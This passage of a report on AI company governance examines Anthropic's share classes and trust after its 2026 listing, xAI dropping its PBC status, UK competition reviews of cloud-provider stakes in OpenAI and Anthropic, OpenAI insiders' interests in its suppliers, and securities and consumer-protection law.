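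Until 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) reduced this to a majority for both. The lower threshold made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs, but it also lets a founder with 51% of the votes and a friendly board end the status without anyone else's support. Founders who want the status to last can write a higher threshold into the certificate. The PBC statute gives the intended beneficiaries no vote and doesn't require a regulator's approval.

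xAI shows how little attention a change of this kind can attract. Elon Musk's company formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, which MediaPost described, show that xAI gave up its PBC status in May 2024. The date was 9 May, so it had held the status for at most 14 months.

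xAI announced no reason and did not answer reporters' questions. Even Musk's own lawyer seems not to have known, because he still described xAI as a PBC in court filings against OpenAI a year later. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the records and accused xAI of having used the status for publicity, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion.

The accusation is plausible but hard to prove without knowing why xAI adopted the status or dropped it. A company might drop it to avoid the yearly public report that Nevada requires, but according to the summary, xAI never published one. If so, the status had placed little burden on the company, and dropping it changed little about how it operated.

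xAI left under Nevada law, so its departure wasn't a test of Delaware's voting rule. It does show that a PBC can abandon its public commitment without explaining itself to the public. OpenAI Group would find this harder, because the OpenAI Foundation must approve any change to its mission. That obstacle comes from OpenAI's agreement with California and the Foundation's special shares, and most PBCs have neither.

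## Control by a trust and founders: Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic created special shares that determine who controls it, and completed the arrangement just before it sold stock to the public. Because the company was never a charity, no attorney general negotiated conditions for its governance.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, counting only shares already issued, by the calculation in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but if they vote together, the other shareholders can't outvote them.

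### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus for investors, lists five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
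| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General matters are those put to shareholders as a whole, such as mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose.

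Class N shares let large partners, including Amazon and Google, invest without voting. When a partner sells these shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert into Class A shares, which the buyer can vote.

The trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg compared Anthropic's structure with that of the New York Times, where a family trust has long elected most of the board. But the family also owns part of the newspaper, while Anthropic's trust has no claim on the company's profits.

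### How one share outvotes all the others

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the total vote, so its number of votes changes with the number of Class A shares. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, it has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion, it has about 12.05 billion. Selling new shares usually dilutes a founder's control, but it doesn't reduce the Class F share's percentage of the vote.

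Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote separately. If they held a tenth of that class, they would have about 55% of the votes on general matters.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, and a majority normally decides. Any four can therefore control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four would own roughly 6% of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair, would need two more founders to agree with them.

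According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the founders' Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares if the founders cannot reach a majority and enough Class A shares take part. The seven founders will always reach a majority if they all vote yes or no, but if one left or abstained, the other six could split evenly. If Class A holders then backed a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F share would split the same way and the proposal would pass.

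The Legal 500's *What Anthropic's Seven S-1 Drafts Show* (2026) finds it surprising that the founders left the tie-break to the public. Its comparison of the drafts also shows that the founders' share was added late. The first confidential draft did not include it and left control with the trust.

### Who chooses the seven directors

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three because those seats are a general matter.

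When Anthropic listed, the founders gained influence over the board from the investors, not from the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as of 7 October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, which give early investors extra rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now decides all three seats.

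The trust had appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, it seems, former White House official Chris Liddell. Its fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. With six directors, a vote could tie three to three, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could therefore lose its majority by failing to fill a seat.

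Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't have to meet some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The audit and pay committees still consist entirely of independent directors.

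### If the trust wants to stop a release

If the trustees believed a new Claude model was too dangerous to release and all seven founders wanted to launch it, the trustees could not order a delay. Anthropic expressly denied them authority over daily management and strategy in its S-1, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. They could advise the company and ask for an outside review of its risk reports, but neither would stop the launch.

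The trustees' real power is over the board. The four directors they appoint could outvote the other three and instruct managers to wait. If any of the four refused, the trustees could replace them. The new directors would owe their duties to Anthropic, not the trust, so they would have to decide for themselves, but they could lawfully accept the revenue lost by waiting.

On paper, the trust can win this dispute if it has filled its four seats and has enough time, but it may run out of time. Anthropic's executives have no explicit duty to bring each release to the board for a decision, and finding a new director takes longer than a weekend. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions. As examples, loops gives handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Selling customers access to a new model is neither of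 these.

Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, could object before the launch if they heard about the danger in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer power to halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees are supposed to be more independent of Anthropic than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are of OpenAI.

The founders would also have ways to resist. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

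Israel's answer was too confident. The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but a company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive, and the founders choose only three of the seven directors. His main protection would be the loyalty of people the company can't easily replace, which is also what brought Altman back. Anthropic's employees might leave with him, and six other founders could threaten to go too. The trustees would have to decide whether stopping one model was worth the risk of losing the people who built it.

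### If the founders want to remove the trust

The founders' 50.1% would not let them remove the trust, because it carries no vote on the trust's four directors. loops found no provision in the October certificate that lets other shareholders override the trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. The founders would also struggle to rewrite the certificate, because Delaware law requires the board to propose the change and the trust chooses most of the board.

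Anthropic has previously described another route, which it called "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog ailabwatch, examined these provisions. By October 2026 the certificate no longer contained such a mechanism, so loops reasoned that it must be in the agreement that governs the trust.

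That agreement was not public on 7 October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that seems to bind the trust and might restrict whom it can appoint. Outsiders could read about the trust's right to choose directors but not the terms on which it might lose that right. loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought the listing might lead it to do so.

Mowshowitz, who analysed the full S-1, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If he is right, Class E shares are important because they provide a check on the trust, even though they have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters. His summary doesn't make clear whether founders and employees could dissolve the trust or only reverse some of its decisions. If they could only reverse decisions, the trust could still appoint directors.

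Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the company stock they have pledged to charity. For example, an employee who owned 100,000 shares and pledged 80,000 would have four times as many votes as one who owned 20,000 and pledged them all. This gives more influence to people who have promised to give their wealth away, but also to those who had the most stock to pledge, many of whom probably joined early and know the founders well. Employees' chosen charities would have more to spend if the share price rose, so a generous employee might have a reason to oppose an expensive delay.

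The founders would probably win this dispute if the employees backed them, and lose it otherwise. A formal vote could settle such a conflict in a more orderly way than the staff revolt at OpenAI did, but it also means the trust can't count on the law to protect it from a popular management team.

### If shareholders want a safety policy dropped

Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers of Class A shares that they can't change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", Protos reported. For example, if a group of large investors proposed that Anthropic abandon its safety testing because it costs too much, the founders could defeat the proposal.

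Even if a deadlock made the founders' share follow the investors' votes, investors could win at most three board seats, and the trust's four directors would still be the majority. A lawsuit would probably fail too, because Delaware's test for how directors balance competing interests is lenient.

Investors can still sell their shares. If many did, the price would fall, making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital and harder to pay employees in stock. Directors who cannot be voted out may care about these effects.

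The structure also blocks shareholders who want more caution. By the end of the year, index-tracking funds may buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to an estimate by the research firm Intropic that Khaleej Times reported. These funds buy a slice of the whole market, so they have reason to fear an accident that damages the wider economy, but they can't outvote the founders either.

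In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting activist shareholders who had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* cited the settlement as a warning about founders who disregard their investors. Anthropic's founders may have better judgement than Meta's, but its public shareholders have no more power to correct them than Meta's do.

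A safety policy is more likely to change from within the company. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders. If the managers and the board agree to weaken a policy, nobody else has enough votes to stop them.

### When the founders' share lapses

The founders' share has no expiry date and can last as long as at least three eligible founders remain. If the number stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after the departure that triggered its end. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

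Until then, fewer people would hold the power as founders left. Four people must agree when there are seven members, three when there are five, and two when there are three. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were among the last three, they could decide every general vote together.

Once the share lapses, Class A holders will elect three of the seven directors and decide general matters. According to Mowshowitz, the employees' Class E shares will expire at the same time, so the founders and employees will no longer be able to overrule the trust by acting together. The trust can still appoint the other four directors as long as it holds the Class T share. It could therefore become more powerful after the founders leave, which is why Mowshowitz expects it to run the company eventually.

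Public shareholders won't be able to replace the remaining directors quickly, because directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. Many companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who doesn't support Anthropic's mission. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But these provisions leave directors so much discretion that they would be a poor substitute for a committed trust.

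### Whether the structure protects the mission

The first argument for the structure is that it protects against the kind of takeover that worried Hart and Zingales. A bidder who cared only about money could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still not control it. The company told investors that its structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger, make an offer for its shares or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

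Dividing power between two bodies also offers more protection than giving it all to one founder. Elon Musk alone has most of the votes at SpaceX. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders to win a general vote and at least one trust-appointed director to win a vote of the full board. If he became reckless, the trust could appoint directors willing to replace him.

Critics object that the trust is less independent than it looks. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but the founders were involved in choosing the first ones. People tend to appoint successors who think as they do, so that first choice can influence the trust for many years. Annual terms make it easy to remove a bad trustee, but also one who often disagrees with the others, because trustees need their colleagues' votes to stay on.

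*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also complains that at least one of the trust's directors has no visible focus on the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz likewise sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

The directors' backgrounds partly support this criticism. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are known for running large organisations, not for studying how AI could go wrong. But the board also needs people who can question a confident chief executive, and someone who has run a drug company has had to wait for permission to sell a product. It would be more worrying if none of the trustees or directors could recognise a dangerous test result.

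A different objection is that the trust may have too much power. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter, who named the "Ben & Jerry's risk" after this arrangement, argue that a mission's guardians may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's trustees might, for example, delay a model so long that a careless competitor took its customers.

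Both objections could be right. The trust may be too weak to stop a particular release, because its power is over who runs Anthropic in the long term and the most dangerous decisions may take only days. But it may still be strong enough to damage the company by appointing poor directors over several years.

The founders' share raises similar doubts about concentrated power. In the prospectus, Anthropic described the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have stayed together through five years of rapid growth, which is some evidence for this but also means they may share blind spots. People often call Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021, a co-founder, but he isn't a member of Founder LLC and has no say in its vote.

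The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces the personal cost of choosing safety over profit but doesn't remove it. At the listing price, their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion in total, or about $21 billion each. A founder who gave away 80% would keep more than $4 billion, and a fall in the share price would shrink both that sum and the donation.

### What Anthropic told investors about the cost

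In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that decisions made in pursuit of its mission "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance" and might reduce the value of Class A shares. Ordinary companies often defend expensive safety work as an investment that will eventually pay for itself, but by including long-term interests, Anthropic warned that some of its decisions might never do so.

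It also told buyers that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders might differ from theirs. The trust's and founders' special voting rights don't depend on how much of the company they own, so they could vote for a policy whose cost fell mostly on others.

Such warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that disappointed investors can't later claim they weren't warned. But the warnings make it easier for directors to defend an expensive delay, since every public shareholder bought shares after Anthropic published them.

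Investors still wanted the shares. Anthropic raised the price from a planned range of $70 to $78 a share to $83, and trading opened at $111.50. Investors may have decided that the company's growth was worth the risk, or they may not have expected it to sacrifice much profit. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had encouraged the second view by playing down the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company.

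Anthropic also described the opposite risk, that it might drift from its mission because of competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff or rapid growth, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus. The company treated this partly as a business problem, because it believes its culture helps it recruit talented people. Investors could therefore lose money whether Anthropic keeps to its mission or abandons it.

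The founders can outvote every public shareholder, but neither their voting power nor the trust reduces the commercial pressure from Anthropic's spending commitments. By its amended filing of 2 November, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, The Tech Portal reported. This total is broader than the roughly $450 billion of cloud contracts in an earlier draft. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, more than half of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that the company held at the end of September.

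## Investor influence and insiders' conflicts of interest

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own part of the company. Their shares carry no votes, but Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with suppliers it depends on. Microsoft has been in a similar position at OpenAI since 2019. Investors like these can affect what a company does without changing the wording of its safety mission, and so can a director or manager who privately owns part of one of its suppliers.

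### What counts as material influence

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can review deals that give one business power over another, even if it falls well short of ownership. British law recognises three levels of such power. Material influence is the ability to affect another business's policy, for example by vetoing some of its proposals. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy in practice, and legal control comes with a controlling share of the votes. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, an investor that already has one level of power can trigger a review by moving up to the next.

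Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of an AI developer and is its only supplier of computing power. If the developer drops a plan to work with a rival cloud company because it fears losing that supply, the supplier has material influence. If the supplier can also dictate which products the developer sells, it has de facto control. Material influence and de facto control have no sharp boundary between them, so the CMA looks at how the companies deal with each other as well as at their contracts.

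"Policy" in this test means a business's behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives. A company's safety mission is relevant only as far as it affects that behaviour.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, 17 days after OpenAI agreed to take Sam Altman back as chief executive. It wanted to know whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control.

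Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had invested over $13 billion, more than anyone else, but its voting rights were limited to typical investor protections. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. For about seven months after Altman's return, Microsoft could send a non-voting observer to the board.

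Microsoft had much more power over OpenAI in practice than its formal rights gave it. Until January 2025 it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. After reading both companies' internal documents, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over the company's commercial policy. The published decision omits most of the examples to protect business secrets.

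OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used this leverage. By then OpenAI wanted to restructure and had an interest in portraying Microsoft as overbearing. But Microsoft itself admitted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

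OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by raising money from other investors, finding other suppliers of computing power and launching a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not dictate its policy.

The CMA's account is probably the best independent evidence of what Microsoft did after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, because the regulator could demand documents from both companies. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement and hardly spoke to the directors afterwards. It temporarily hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without this support, but that his colleagues had also played an important part. Microsoft's role in choosing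 the new board was indirect and not decisive.

An investor with no seat on the board could therefore help to reverse a charity's decision within days, mainly by giving the staff somewhere else to work. This supports the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that employees and suppliers can put more pressure on a mission-led company than its shareholders do.

The CMA still found no merger to review, because Microsoft had not gained a higher level of control over OpenAI. It could not review how Microsoft first gained material influence, because too much time had passed since 2019. It had not investigated then because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. When Microsoft briefed it on the $10 billion investment of 2023, it took no action because it thought Microsoft already had material influence.

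### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

The CMA reviewed Anthropic's two largest partnerships in 2024 and reached different conclusions about them:

| Partnership | Investor's influence | Why there was no merger to review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | High degree of material influence since 2019 | Microsoft had not gained de facto control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Left undecided | Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small |
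| Google and Anthropic | No material influence | Google had not reached even the lowest level of control |

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which it could convert into non-voting shares, and had become the company's primary cloud supplier. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Amazon could also consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Such rights can contribute to material influence, but the CMA did not have to decide whether they did, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant product in the UK.

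Anthropic has grown much larger since then. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report that cites The Information. If 1% of that came from British customers, Anthropic passed the old £70 million threshold in three months. A similar deal today would be much less likely to escape review on the grounds that Anthropic was too small.

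Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and had no right to appoint a director. Its consultation rights were the same as or similar to those of other investors. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that the consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its investigation of Amazon. Anthropic's published certificate of incorporation would not have revealed them, because side letters are private contracts.

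Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the same three partnerships in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or a claim on revenue. In some cases they had also received rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to limit the developer's dealings with rivals. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they raised on their investors' cloud services, and the investors received confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it hard for a developer to change suppliers and could leave other companies short of computing power and engineers, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

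### Why a merger review can miss pressure on a mission

A merger authority assesses whether a deal reduces competition, but pressure to neglect safety can increase competition. In the invented example, a company considered delaying a release by three months to reduce the chance of an accident. If its largest investor persuaded it not to wait, customers would have another product to choose from sooner and rivals would have to respond, so a regulator concerned only with competition would have no reason to object.

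The legal thresholds also have little to do with safety. Anthropic's UK sales helped to decide the Amazon case, although the danger from an AI model doesn't depend on its developer's sales in Britain. An investor can damage a mission as much by exerting the same pressure for five years as by gaining more power, but only a gain in power creates a new merger.

The CMA warned that its Microsoft decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Digital rights campaigners criticised the outcome, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Even a full investigation would have examined whether rivals could get OpenAI's models and computing power, not whether OpenAI tested those models for long enough.

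### Microsoft's rights after the recapitalisation

Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, a stake worth around $135 billion and slightly larger than the nonprofit's. Fortune reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. An independent panel of experts must now verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verifies such a claim or 2030, whichever comes first. In return, it gave up its rights over OpenAI's consumer hardware and its exclusive position as a cloud supplier.

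OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft, but it also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If it has to pay whether or not it uses the machines, it would save less money by pausing training and give up more growth. The companies renegotiated again in 2026, which allowed OpenAI to form alliances with Amazon and Google, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*. OpenAI can more easily resist any one supplier when it has several large ones, but it also has more partners who want it to grow.

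Microsoft still can't choose OpenAI Group's directors, but it does have access to OpenAI's technology. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model but has no authority over Microsoft's products. When the companies announced the deal, they said Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI would come with appropriate safety guardrails, but did not explain who would decide what was appropriate.

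Google's relationship with DeepMind shows that an outright owner is in a much stronger position than an investor. Google bought the laboratory in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google refused. DeepMind could not look for another investor, as OpenAI did, because Google already owned it. No competition authority had a reason to intervene, because the refusal did not change who controlled DeepMind.

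### Loyalty and private benefit

A company may do business with its own directors and managers. The duty of loyalty requires them to disclose their interest and not to put it ahead of the company's. Such a deal is much easier to defend in court if well-informed directors with no stake in it approved it, or if its terms were fair.

Suppose an AI company's chief executive owns 5% of a chip maker, and the AI company signs a $20 billion contract that earns the chip maker $2 billion in profit. His share of that profit is $100 million. If another supplier would have provided equally good chips for $19 billion, the AI company has lost $1 billion on a deal that benefited him. If the chip maker made the best offer, he has still gained $100 million, but the AI company has lost nothing. Outsiders who know only the size of his stake and of the contract cannot tell which happened.

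Even a fair contract can create a conflict over safety. A chief executive with a stake in a chip supplier gains whenever his company buys more of its chips, so he has a personal reason to oppose a pause in training. Even if he took no part in negotiating the contract, he would still help decide how quickly the company trained its next model. OpenAI's 2019 rules restricted directors who held a stake in its own partnership, but a stake in a supplier would not have counted.

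Under federal tax law, a charity can lose its tax exemption if its earnings go to insiders, or if it serves private interests more than incidentally. The law also penalizes individual deals that overpay insiders. If a charity paid $10 million for a service worth $6 million from a director's company, the director could owe a 25% tax on the $4 million excess, or $1 million, and would have to return the excess. Failing to return it could add a further tax of $8 million. Managers who knowingly approved the payment could also owe tax.

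These rules protect the OpenAI Foundation's own money fairly well, but OpenAI Group does most of the purchasing. The penalty can also cover payments by a business that the charity controls. It is less clear whether that includes a company in which the charity owns about a quarter of the shares but chooses the whole board.

### What OpenAI's leaders own

Musk's lawsuit brought out documents about investments that OpenAI's leaders hold in its suppliers and partners. *OpenAI Report Card* lists three main examples:

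| Company | Insider's interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, a chip maker | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after OpenAI's agreement with California |
| Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying electricity |
| Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents | Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, is its chief executive | One of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" |

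Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion, mostly because of Helion. D'Angelo's interest may matter more for safety than its size suggests, because in September 2024 he was a member of the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back models and so reduce OpenAI's need for chips.

The campaigners call these dealings "a pattern of self-dealing". The filings support a narrower claim, that people who run OpenAI have financial interests in companies it deals with. They don't establish that OpenAI paid too much or passed over a better supplier, or that these people influenced the contracts. The trial didn't resolve these questions, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

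In 2024, after reports about Altman's investments, Taylor told The Wall Street Journal that Altman had followed OpenAI's policies and been open about his holdings. Taylor said this before the Cerebras contract, so it isn't evidence of who approved the deal or what alternatives they considered. Minutes and competing offers from the time would be a much better defence. Taylor's own position at Sierra also makes him a less convincing judge of other people's conflicts.

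The House Oversight Committee, which conducts investigations for the US House of Representatives, wrote to Altman in May 2026 and opened an inquiry. It can demand documents and question witnesses in public, but it can't fine OpenAI or cancel a contract. Ten state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, in a letter to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The inquiry and the letter show that officials think the allegations deserve attention, but they don't establish that the allegations are true.

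A larger group of 42 attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over other matters, including its advertising, use of personal data and treatment of children. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which says it is cooperating (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

### What securities law adds

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the SEC. People who bought the shares can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or misleads investors by omitting one. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Laws against fraud already cover OpenAI's private share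 sales, but a public offering would add this stricter liability.

The company must also disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or senior manager has a material interest. The rule exempts someone whose only interest is a shareholding, if all the company's insiders together own less than 10% of the other business. Altman's Helion stake would exceed 10% if Helion were worth less than $17 billion. The three Cerebras shareholders might fall below the limit even though the contract is worth $20 billion. The exemption would not cover Taylor, because he runs Sierra. Even if the exemption applied, OpenAI would have to mention a holding if leaving it out made the rest of the prospectus misleading.

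The SEC can require a company to explain a conflict of interest more clearly, but it has no power to decide whether the company is serving humanity. A company could lawfully announce that it would ignore its safety staff whenever their advice threatened revenue, as long as this was true and the prospectus covered the resulting risks. Anthropic has instead warned its investors that its mission may cost them money, and the law treats both disclosures the same way.

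Securities-fraud suits compensate investors, not people harmed by an unsafe model. If a company concealed a failed safety test and its shares fell from $100 to $60 when this came out, a shareholder might recover $40 a share. If the price never fell, the shareholder would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the model was. The threat of these suits still gives directors a reason not to exaggerate the company's safety work, and the disclosures can help attorneys general who do have authority over its mission.

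### Where OpenAI's listing stands

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an IPO. The company had not settled the timing, the number of shares or the price, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote (Engadget, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). A confidential filing lets a company prepare for a listing without publishing its accounts or its warnings to investors (The Paypers, *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*).

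In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) notes that The New York Times had reported in June that the company was already leaning towards a delay. A top consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares rose and quickly fell. OpenAI therefore also had a commercial reason to wait, though safety may have strengthened the case.

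Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 4 November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, the IPO was expected in the first half of that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). OpenAI had not fixed a date.

Investors had become harder to persuade. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its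 balance sheet at the end of September. But it had committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

On 3 December Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would become a public company and that its business figures would therefore face closer scrutiny. He wrote that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. NTV reported that managers had asked staff to prioritise projects that would soon earn revenue over attracting more users, though press accounts differ on whether the memo favoured short-term or long-term revenue. It is unclear whether the six-month target covers safety research, which often takes longer to produce results. The memo suggests that a planned listing can change a company's priorities before it sells any shares to the public.

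OpenAI must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to investors. Outsiders may have little more than two weeks before that marketing starts to study its accounts, its contracts with Microsoft and its leaders' interests in its suppliers.

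## Suing over misleading safety claims and public danger

Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares, while consumer-protection law covers what a company tells its customers and the public. An attorney general can enforce consumer-protection law against any business, whether or not a charity controls it or anyone signed a contract about safety.

Suing over misleading claims can give a safety promise legal force that a company's founding documents don't. Suppose an AI company's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI "responsibly", and the company cuts safety testing from eight weeks to three. A court has little to enforce in the certificate, but if the company's website still states that it tests every model for eight weeks, the statement is false and the state can sue over it.

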